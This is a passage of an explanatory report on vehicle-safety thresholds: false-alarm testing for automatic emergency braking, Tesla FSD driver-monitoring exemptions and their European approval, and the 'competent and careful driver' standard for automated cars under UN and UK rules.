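If the tolerable rate is one false stop per 100,000 hours, the company needs about 300,000 hours of driving without a false stop. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would take 300 days. If there is a single false stop, the total required rises to about 474,000 hours, including those already driven.

The same formula shows a weakness in the Annex B example. Driving 200,000 km without a false alarm would give only 63% confidence that the system meets a target of one per 200,000 km. For 95% confidence, the test would have to be about three times as long. ISO suggests the collision model may be cautious enough to make the longer test unnecessary, but allows companies to raise C if the model is not.

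The calculation assumes that test driving resembles customers' driving in roads, weather and traffic, that engineers notice every false alarm, and that the software stays the same. Strictly, a software change restarts the count. ISO acknowledges that the required distance can be impractical and lets companies use simulation and experience with similar systems to reduce it. But a simulation can reveal a false alarm only if it reproduces its cause.

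Rare scenarios are the hardest problem. A situation that triggers a false stop once per million hours has a 26% chance of appearing in a 300,000-hour test. Fifty different situations like this would together cause one false stop per 20,000 hours, five times the tolerable rate. A 300,000-hour test would reveal about 13 of them. If engineers fixed all 13, the remaining 37 would still cause one false stop per 27,000 hours, and another test of the same length would reveal about 10 more.

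Large fleets encounter rare situations often. If a million cars each drive an hour a day with a system that exactly meets the target of one false stop per 100,000 hours, the fleet will have ten false stops a day.

### Who bears the risk

Criteria based on average crash statistics can be criticized for hiding who bears the risk. In Annex B, ISO aims to protect the "end user of the vehicle", but a needless stop can also injure people in the car behind, who did not choose the system. The average includes crashes caused by drunk or distracted drivers, so a careful driver may face less risk than average today and gain less from AEB. The model also includes only two cars, although a motorcyclist behind the braking car is more likely to suffer a serious injury.

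ISO also notes that metal bridges can trigger radar-based braking and that most people drive a few routes repeatedly. Someone who commutes over such a bridge might therefore experience a false stop every day, even if the fleet's average rate of false stops is very low. ISO partly addresses this by telling companies not to accept a scenario in which a particular vehicle systematically behaves incorrectly, however rare the problem is across the fleet. This protects the commuter only if someone discovers the problem with the bridge, and it does not protect motorcyclists in general.

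A company could set a separate limit for each exposed group, but testing them all would be expensive. To show that each of ten groups faces no more than one false stop per 100,000 hours, it would need 300,000 hours without a false stop for each group, or 3 million in total. Simulation would be cheaper. The company could rerun the Annex B model with a motorcycle behind the car and count serious injuries instead of collisions. Averages still help detect a system that brakes needlessly too often overall, but companies should also make separate estimates for the people most at risk.

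### The American rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) took a different approach in 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* specifies what a car must do on a test track but sets no tolerable rate of false alarms on the road.

The rule requires AEB on all new cars and light trucks. In the tests, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy, in daylight and in the dark. Any contact counts as a failure. AEB must also work above the tested speeds, up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians.

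NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. It put the net benefit at $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion. The cost includes only software and hardware, not crashes caused by needless braking. But NHTSA values a life at $11.6 million, so additional needless braking would have to do as much harm as about 500 deaths a year to cancel out even the lower estimate. The rule would therefore probably have a positive balance of risks even if it made false alarms more common.

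Two tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches at roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both, AEB may add no more than 0.25 g of braking. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

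Industry groups objected that the two test scenarios reveal little about false alarms on real roads, and that a manufacturer could program a car to pass them. NHTSA agreed that the tests were "by no means comprehensive" but kept them as a minimum, arguing that it could not test every situation and that manufacturers remain responsible for safety defects. The tests can stop old problems from returning, but a car could pass both and still brake unnecessarily under metal bridges.

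Carmakers objected mainly to the ban on any contact. They argued that a car that must always avoid a collision has to brake earlier, when it is less clear that the danger is real. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their trade association, proposed allowing impacts with pedestrians at up to 25 km/h in tests above 30 km/h, which it said would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10%. NHTSA answered that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed and that well-designed systems should not produce false alarms.

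A rough calculation suggests that the ban on contact matters less than the higher test speeds. If the brakes reach 0.9 g instantly, a car must start braking to avoid a stationary obstacle 0.6 seconds before it would hit it at 40 km/h, the top speed in earlier American tests with a stopped vehicle, and 1.3 seconds before at 80 km/h. Allowing a 25 km/h impact in a 60 km/h test would give the software only about 0.16 seconds longer to decide.

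The evidence that carmakers could meet the rule was mixed. NHTSA tested six cars from the 2023 model year. The best car avoided contact at least once in every test with a vehicle ahead, but in only two of five attempts at the hardest test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reported that 33 of 194 systems avoided the pedestrian dummy in all its daytime tests, and 12 of 114 did so in all its nighttime tests. NHTSA said the results were inconsistent because nobody had yet designed a car to meet the rule. It also relied on a 1972 court decision that allows it to require improvements in technology.

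NHTSA considered replacing its false-alarm tests with a requirement to document compliance with process standards such as ISO 21448. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported the idea. Other carmakers opposed it, and safety advocates said that documents should supplement tests, not replace them. NHTSA decided to keep the tests, noting that it could still request such documents during an investigation.

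NHTSA also dropped a proposal to make cars record significant AEB activations, such as those that reduce speed by more than 20 km/h. The NTSB and IIHS supported recording. Carmakers cited cost, privacy and limited storage, and the supplier Bosch argued that the data could not show whether a decision to brake was reasonable. Bosch's argument is a good reason not to rely on the recorder alone, but even a count of activations would help investigators identify models that brake unusually often.

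Without such records, regulators rely heavily on drivers' complaints to find needless braking after cars go on sale. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024) linked to its report on a federal investigation of braking issues in 3 million Hondas. Honda was also among the companies that warned NHTSA the new rule would cause more false alarms.

### The rule's status in late 2026

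After carmakers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, the agency made only small changes to the rule in November 2024. The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The court put the case on hold the following month, after the new Trump administration decided to review the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The extension is still a proposal, despite the headline.

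Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposed two-year postponement an "unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the federal AEB rule would save 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay would mean 724 more deaths, or fewer if some carmakers meet the standard early. Most new cars will have some form of AEB in the meantime. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported in December that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles, though that promise required much less of the systems than the rule does.

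NHTSA is also asking the public for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. The recording requirement it dropped in 2024 would eventually have supplied some of that data.

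## When Tesla's driver monitoring warns an inattentive driver

Automatic emergency braking needs cutoffs for what lies ahead of the car, but a car that steers, brakes and changes lanes under a driver's supervision also needs cutoffs for the driver's inattention. The software uses a cabin camera to estimate where the driver is looking, and applies a rule for how long the driver can look away before the car warns them, strengthens the warning and eventually stops.

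Tesla sells one such system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, the driver stays responsible and has to catch the software's mistakes in time to correct them. Like Uber's test car in Tempe, FSD depends on human attention, but its supervisors are customers who may use it every day for years.

A strict monitor annoys attentive drivers with needless warnings, and they may learn to silence the warnings without thinking or find a way to fool the camera. If the monitor is lenient, it misses inattentive drivers. This does no harm while the software drives well, but the driver won't be ready to step in when the software makes a mistake.

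### The warning sequence in UN Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) limits how long a car approved in Europe may wait before each warning. UNECE is the United Nations commission through which governments negotiate vehicle standards. The original version of the regulation took effect in September 2024 and sets these limits for speeds above 10 km/h:

| Latest moment for each step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, but eyes confirmed on the road |
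|---|---|---|---|
| First request to look at the road or hold the wheel | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Order to take control at once | 13 seconds | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 seconds | 30 seconds |

Manufacturers may warn sooner or skip stages. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres in 5 seconds and 650 metres in 18.

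A driver counts as visually disengaged when their eyes or head point away from every area currently relevant to driving. The manufacturer specifies those areas but cannot include the dashboard. Looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again. On these numbers alone, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every 5 and never get a warning. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances but lets them choose the method.

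Carmakers must also have a way to lock drivers out of the system for the rest of a journey, no later than the second time their inattention makes the car begin a safe stop. A car may not start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, while it is warning the driver.

UNECE explains in the introduction to the regulation that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. It also acknowledges that monitors cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. It does not explain why the limit for looking away is five seconds.

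### Tesla's five exemption requests

FSD did not comply with Regulation 171, so Tesla applied for approval under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which covers technology that is incompatible with existing rules. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for the application, lists five requests for exemption from the regulation as first amended:

1. On motorways, FSD may start manoeuvres itself and need not ask drivers to hold the wheel, provided the car can monitor them visually.
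2. FSD may do the same on all other roads.
3. FSD may start a manoeuvre even if the monitor has found the driver inattentive or is giving a warning.
4. FSD may corner harder than the regulation allows. The original limit for cars is a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s².
5. FSD may sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected, to keep up with the surrounding traffic.

Tesla argues that the existing restrictions make FSD less useful and comfortable, which discourages people from adopting a system that would make roads safer. This argument holds only if a person supervising FSD under the looser rules is safer than the same person driving by hand.

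There is a reasonable case for the first two requests. A driver who watches the road with their hands in their lap can see a hazard coming, and repeated reminders to touch the wheel might irritate them without making them more attentive. But they would need time to move their hands to the wheel, and on a city street they may not have much.

The third request is harder to defend, because a distracted driver cannot check whether a lane change is safe. Blocking the lane change can also cause problems, for instance when the car's lane is about to end. A narrow exception would cover such cases, but Tesla asked for a general one.

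### Attentive drivers or a lenient monitor

To support the third request, Tesla counted 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America between 6 October and 5 December 2025. The car had warned the driver in the seven seconds before 2.5% of them, and had asked the driver to look at the road before 0.6%. Tesla concluded that drivers are highly attentive during lane changes. The 2.5% amounts to about 13 million lane changes, or more than 200,000 a day.

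A monitor that misses most inattentive drivers would also produce a low rate of warnings. Suppose for simplicity that it never gives a false alarm. If it catches 90% of inattentive drivers, a warning rate of 2.5% means that drivers were inattentive before about 2.8% of lane changes. If it catches only 10%, the same rate means they were inattentive before 25%. Tesla's count cannot show which is true, because it includes only the inattentive drivers the monitor caught.

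The rate also depends on what triggers a warning. In about three-quarters of the lane changes that followed a warning, the warning was only a request to hold the wheel. If Tesla withheld those requests, as it proposed to do in Europe, the rate would fall from 2.5% to 0.6% even if drivers behaved as before. Under a five-second cutoff like the UN's, a driver who looked away for the four seconds before a lane change would count as attentive.

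The count could also overstate inattention, since some warnings are false alarms and some drivers will have looked back at the road before the car changed lanes. Tesla could find out how often the monitor misses inattention by asking people to review a random sample of cabin recordings and comparing their judgements with the monitor's output.

Even if the monitor were perfect, this count would not be good evidence for the third request, which concerns what the car may do when the driver is distracted. A low rate of warnings shows at most that drivers are rarely distracted. Tesla would need to compare lane changes that followed a warning with those that did not.

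Tesla reported 42 minor collisions in 377 million FSD lane changes, but did not separate the lane changes that followed a warning from the rest. If those lane changes were no riskier than the others, about one of the 42 collisions would have followed a warning. If they were ten times as risky, about nine would have, and the overall collision rate would be the same.

### Tesla's crash data

Tesla argues that regulators should assess the driver, the monitor and the software together. It reports that Teslas using FSD on North American roads had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with safety features such as emergency braking. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, so the company can't blame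 drivers who took over at the last moment.

If FSD caused a reduction of that size, it would be a strong reason to tolerate some inattention, but Tesla describes the results as "observational associations" and not as causal estimates. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla says its comparison does not control for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day and lighting, or the complexity of the situation.

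A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and every car has one major collision per million miles in good weather and five in bad weather. If 5% of FSD miles but 25% of manual miles are in bad weather, FSD will have 1.2 collisions per million miles and manual driving will have 2, so FSD would appear to prevent 40% of collisions. Selection would have to be much stronger to produce a 69% difference, so it may not explain the whole result, but nobody can tell from these data how much it explains.

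Tesla states that it conducted the lane-change study with the North American version of its driver monitor, and the crash data also come from North American customers. The results may understate how attentive European drivers will be if the European monitor is stricter, or overstate it if that monitor is more lenient.

Tesla's European test fleet drove about 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that the company attributed to FSD. By the formula used for false alarms in emergency braking, this gives 95% confidence only that such collisions happen less than once per 264,000 miles. Tesla had also trained these operators to intervene as little as possible, so their record is better evidence about the software than about how well customers will supervise it.

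### How well people supervise capable automation

The NTSB concluded after the Tempe crash that people are poor at catching rare failures in automated systems. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, applies the same point to FSD in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*. It argues that drivers become worse at supervising a system as it appears more capable, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not eliminate it.

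Better software does not always make the car safer, because drivers may pay less attention as it improves. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver is inattentive 2% of the time. If the two are unrelated, a mistake goes uncorrected about once every 50,000 km. Now suppose an update reduces mistakes to one every 10,000 km, but drivers relax and are inattentive 20% of the time. A mistake still goes uncorrected about once every 50,000 km. If a monitor had kept inattention at 2%, this would have happened only once every 500,000 km, so a strict cutoff can remain valuable as the software improves.

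Tesla offers evidence that its drivers do not relax. It analysed 28,307 lane changes by its European engineering cars, some with FSD and some without, and recorded whether the driver made a relevant check in the five seconds before crossing the line. Drivers checked before 92.4% of left lane changes with FSD and 90.7% without it. For right lane changes, the figures were 91.8% and 81.4%.

These results are evidence against the idea that supervising a car immediately makes people careless. But the drivers worked with the system professionally, a single glance at a mirror, a side window or the car's own screen was enough to count, and the monitor itself classified the glances. Tesla says demonstration drives by people who were not trained safety drivers produced consistent results. Such drives cannot show what happens after months of uneventful commuting, when complacency is most likely.

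Tesla also reports that drivers on North American highways had a third as many fatigue events per mile with FSD as without it. Again, Tesla's monitor counted the events, and drivers chose when to use FSD. Tesla's cars have encouraged drivers they detect as drowsy to "stay focused with FSD". If someone receives that message while driving manually and then switches FSD on, the fatigue event presumably counts against manual driving, even though the tired driver is now using FSD.

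None of these studies assigned drivers to FSD at random or tested how they responded when it failed. Researchers would learn more by having ordinary people use the system for several weeks on a simulator or closed course, introducing a failure without warning, and comparing how quickly drivers respond when their hands are on the wheel and when they are off it.

Crash investigations give more direct evidence of harm, though from selected cases. In March 2026, the NTSB found that drivers' overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. According to ETSC, NTSB head Jennifer Homendy said that such systems across the industry "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements."

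American Tesla owners have also found ways around the monitor. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, 17 of them posted in 2026. Some owners get past the camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves. One man who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved.

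The videos show that the monitor can miss even an unconscious driver, which makes it harder to treat a low rate of warnings as proof of attention. They can't be used to estimate how common this is, because people chose which videos to post. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked the US transportation secretary in September whether the camera still works when a driver covers it or wears sunglasses. He also objected to the "stay focused" message, since a drowsy driver is in poor condition to supervise the car.

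NHTSA has two open investigations of FSD. One concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. The other concerns whether the software detects when glare or other conditions degrade its cameras and then warns the driver. Failing to do so would be especially dangerous with an inattentive driver, because the car might give no sign that the driver needed to take over.

### RDW's reasons for approving FSD

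RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD on 10 April 2026. Drivers in the Netherlands may take their hands off the wheel, provided they watch the road and can take over immediately. Before using FSD for the first time, they must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). If a driver is persistently inattentive, the car temporarily locks them out of FSD.

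RDW based its public case largely on the monitor. In April it wrote that "continuous strict monitoring" made FSD safer than other driver assistance systems. By June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described FSD as "at least as safe" as those systems. RDW did not explain the change, and neither statement mentioned Tesla's request to let the car start manoeuvres while the driver is distracted.

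The comparison with other assistance systems is a weak test if those systems do little for safety. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) cites research by IIHS, the American insurers' institute, that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Emergency braking and lane-keeping technology, which European law already requires, may provide most of the benefit. RDW also ran a more demanding test, comparing FSD test cars with recent Teslas that lacked FSD but met European safety rules. It has not published the results.

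RDW's investigation lasted more than 18 months and included over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected its data, had its own experts review the statistics and used data from 1.8 million km of European driving. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Tesla had also given RDW its self-published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. RDW answered that it had not relied solely on information from Tesla.

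RDW also stresses that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable. This is a fair response to critics who point to American crashes and sleeping drivers. But it also weakens Tesla's main evidence about drivers, since the 513 million lane changes and the lower collision rates come from North America. Without those figures, the evidence that ordinary Europeans will stay attentive comes mainly from trained test drivers, demonstration drives and whatever RDW observed in its own tests.

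Experience since the approval could fill the gap. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. RDW did not define "relevant", but if it means there were no serious crashes, the record gives 95% confidence that they happen less than once per 8 million km. This is encouraging but shows almost nothing about the rate of fatal crashes, which are far rarer than that even among ordinary drivers. RDW requires Tesla to report every month instead of every year, and TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported in late November that no incident had yet required RDW to intervene.

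### Objections from ETSC and other countries

ETSC sent RDW nine questions, several of them about the monitor. It asked how the car determines that a driver's hands are available, whether one hand is enough, and what happens if the driver is holding a phone. It also asked for measurements of how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and for RDW's assessment of overreliance after days, weeks and months of use. An outsider would need these facts to judge whether the monitor is strict, and Tesla could probably provide most of them without revealing how its software works.

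RDW responded in general terms to calls for openness, saying that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval and that it cannot always disclose the substance. Popa reports that the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested confidentiality in 2024. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which the company pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. This pressure is a reason to want the evidence made public, though it does not show that RDW gave way.

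Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval without doing their own tests, and by mid-September Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so. At a July meeting, a Swiss representative asked who would monitor FSD in countries that adopt the approval. ETSC reported that RDW answered that it would discuss any situation that arose in one of these countries with that country's authorities. ETSC wants independent investigators to examine crashes that involve assisted driving, because a software fault in one car is present in thousands of others. Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to do this.

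Larger countries were more hesitant. France objected to how FSD handled speed and monitored drivers. It first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then said in September that it would run its own tests. Germany and others were also uneasy about letting drivers set FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. The original version of Regulation 171 bans default settings of this kind.

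Tesla responded by cutting the maximum to 10% and renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The setting now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). Tesla also changed the monitor to warn inattentive drivers earlier and to require drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The wheel requirement matters mainly on German motorways without a speed limit, since few European roads have a limit above 130 km/h.

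The changes show that Tesla could tighten the cutoffs and still offer the service. They also raise a question about the April approval, because RDW had called the monitoring strict and other governments then obtained stricter monitoring.

### The EU-wide vote

A committee of member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Twelve countries, most of them small, have recognised the Dutch decision so far, most recently Italy. Germany's transport minister came out in favour in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France's transport minister followed on 4 December, but asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system's performance on French roads (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving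 Technology at EU Level*).

According to Jakobi, the European Commission, which is drafting the decision, has written that all parties involved still think technical changes are needed to resolve safety concerns. If the vote fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

If it succeeds, Article 40 of the same law would oblige the Commission to seek matching changes to Regulation 171, so an exemption for Tesla could become the basis of the rule for every carmaker. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private and gives outside experts no formal way to comment. It wants public discussion before any vote and supports a call by the United Kingdom and Japan to pause work on loosening the regulation until there is more evidence from European roads.

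## The "competent and careful driver" standard for driverless cars

Tesla's FSD leaves a person in charge of the car, so regulators could base part of its approval on how well the car monitors that person. A driverless car has no one to monitor, so regulators have to decide how well the software itself must drive. Many require the car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The phrase doesn't specify how quickly this driver reacts, how hard they brake or how often they crash, so someone has to set those numbers or find a way to judge a car without them.

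### The simulated drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping. On roads where pedestrians are banned and the two directions of traffic are separated, the car drives itself and the driver may do something else until the system signals them to take over. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

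*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prohibits an automated driving system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex helps regulators decide which collisions are preventable. It simulates a competent and careful driver in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away from an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. The system should avoid any crash that the simulated driver can avoid.

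The annex offers two simulated drivers. The first notices a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking, then 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The second driver anticipates risks and reacts within 0.75 seconds of one appearing. This driver normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s², but at up to 6 m/s² if the situation becomes critical.

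### One cut-in, worked through

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 90 km/h and a car in the next lane at 60 km/h. When the slower car is 18.5 metres ahead, it begins to drift into the automated car's lane at 1 metre per second. With a lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, the first simulated driver would respond like this:

| Seconds after the drift begins | Event | Gap between the cars |
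|---|---|---|
| 0 | The other car starts to move sideways | 18.5 m |
| 0.38 | The driver notices | 15.4 m |
| 0.78 | The driver has evaluated the risk | 12.0 m |
| 1.15 | The other car's front wheel is 30 cm over the line | 8.9 m |
| 1.53 | Braking begins | 5.8 m |
| 2.13 | Braking reaches full force | 1.2 m |
| 2.37 | The cars collide at a relative speed of about 15 km/h | 0 m |

The crash is unpreventable by the first driver's standard. The second driver would start to brake after only 0.75 seconds, with 12 metres left, and could avoid the crash by braking at 4 m/s², so it is preventable by that driver's standard.

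The main text of the regulation settles the matter for cut-ins with a formula. If v is the difference in speed, the system must avoid a collision when the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

measured when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm over the line. This is the time needed by a car that starts braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. The rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Here v is 8.33 metres per second, so the limit is 1.04 seconds. The cars are 1.07 seconds apart, so the system must avoid the crash, although the first simulated driver would not.

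The formula gives manufacturers and regulators a clear answer, but only for a narrow set of cases. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises the regulation for assuming a particular simplified description of each situation, and compares how the simulated drivers perform in such descriptions with how they perform in recorded traffic. In the example above, the other car drifts at a constant speed, whereas a real driver might hesitate, swerve or brake halfway across. City streets also present far more than three kinds of danger.

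### Regulation 185 and the missing pass mark

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, which cover driverless cars much more broadly. UN News (2026) reported support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. There are two regulations because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). The global regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

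Regulation 185 requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". It has no equivalent of the cut-in formula to set a pass mark for the whole system. Instead, the manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the car is safe enough. It must also show that it manages safety properly as an organisation, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report problems after launch. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

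A guidance document will explain how to apply the human comparison. Manufacturers should explain how they define a competent and careful driver and how they take account of national differences, according to a summary of the relevant amendment on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation (*ADS guidance and interpretation document*). They may compare the car with a simulated driver, as in Regulation 157, check whether it behaves as a careful driver would, or combine methods. No approach is presumed to be better than another. The forum plans to adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

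The manufacturer therefore decides first what "careful" means, and the approval authority decides whether to accept that definition. One respondent to a British government inquiry stated that courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive and respond to a hazard. The first driver in Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds. In the cut-in above, a driver who took 1.6 seconds would hit the other car at about 29 km/h instead of 15 km/h. A manufacturer could defend either response time, but the longer one would excuse more crashes.

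### Arguments about flexibility

The best reason for leaving the definition open is that driverless vehicles differ so much. A lorry that uses only motorways and a taxi that works in a city centre face different hazards, and a test that suits one may be irrelevant to the other. Fixed tests also give manufacturers a reason to design for the test, as carmakers pointed out in the dispute over false alarms in emergency braking. AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports the global regulation's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. A safety case can also cover hazards that the manufacturer has thought of but regulators have not.

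Consumer Reports (2026) objects that comparing a car with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria for judging the comparison. Without independent review of the safety case, the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough, and the case becomes a "documentation exercise". Regulation 185 reduces this risk by requiring an authority to assess the case and allowing the authority to run its own tests. But the authority needs staff who can find weaknesses in a safety case written by people who know the system far better than they do.

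This may become harder as the technology changes. Some developers now use a single AI model for all of the driving, from interpreting the camera images to deciding what to do. Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that people have limited insight into why such systems make their decisions, which makes it difficult to trace the cause of an accident. A manufacturer can still present test results for these systems, but it will struggle to argue from the design that the car will behave well in situations nobody tested.

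Mutual recognition of approvals adds a further risk. If 20 authorities interpret "careful" in different ways, a manufacturer can apply to the most lenient one and sell the car in the other countries. The guidance should narrow the differences, and regulators have set up regular workshops to compare how they apply the rules. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some of its assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement.

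### Britain's three candidate standards

Britain has explained its choice of standard more fully than most countries. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. They considered three standards:

1. The car is as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
2. It is as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault.
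3. It is safer overall than the average human driver.

The third option is the least demanding, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The second option is the most demanding if it means that the car must never be at fault, since even careful people occasionally make mistakes. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In 2022 the Commissions left the choice to ministers, recommending that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard.

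The government at the time proposed the first option. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it. Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

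The Department for Transport asked for evidence on this standard in 2025. Its summary of the 80 replies, *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 11 safety and road-user groups, 9 insurers and 7 developers or manufacturers among the respondents, but no disability groups or academic institutions. Some respondents thought "careful and competent" too low, because machines do not get distracted and the public would expect more of them. Others thought it a realistic balance between safety and early use. A few argued that nobody could measure it, since the courts have never defined it in absolute terms.

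DfT also commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it is higher than the level of an average driver. They often found the phrase "competent and careful" ambiguous. One suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. Separate research by DG Cities found that a standard above competent and careful could significantly increase public support for driverless cars.

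DfT's consultation document *Automated vehicles*, published in June 2026, proposes setting the standard at "careful and competent" and no higher. The consultation closed on 9 September. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and DfT expects the wider legal framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### Behaviours instead of crash statistics

Some respondents wanted a numerical threshold, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or safety equal to that of the safest few per cent of drivers. DfT rejected this for several reasons. No company operates driverless cars at scale in Britain, so trials will not soon produce enough data for statistically significant conclusions. Crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash data also shows a problem only after someone has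 been hurt, and the transport secretary has to judge safety before then.

These are good reasons not to make a crash target the only test for approval, but weaker reasons for having no numerical target at all. A government could approve a car on other evidence and announce the crash rate it must achieve within, say, its first 50 million miles. The Act already requires the transport secretary to assess the fleet's performance every year, and a bad result would be easier to act on if everyone had agreed in advance what counts as one.

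DfT proposes ten principles instead, most of which describe how a car should behave. It should obey traffic laws, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, behave predictably, interact safely with other road users and emergency services, and drive itself only within the limits of its design. DfT reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, together they will be as safe as such drivers, and roads will become safer.

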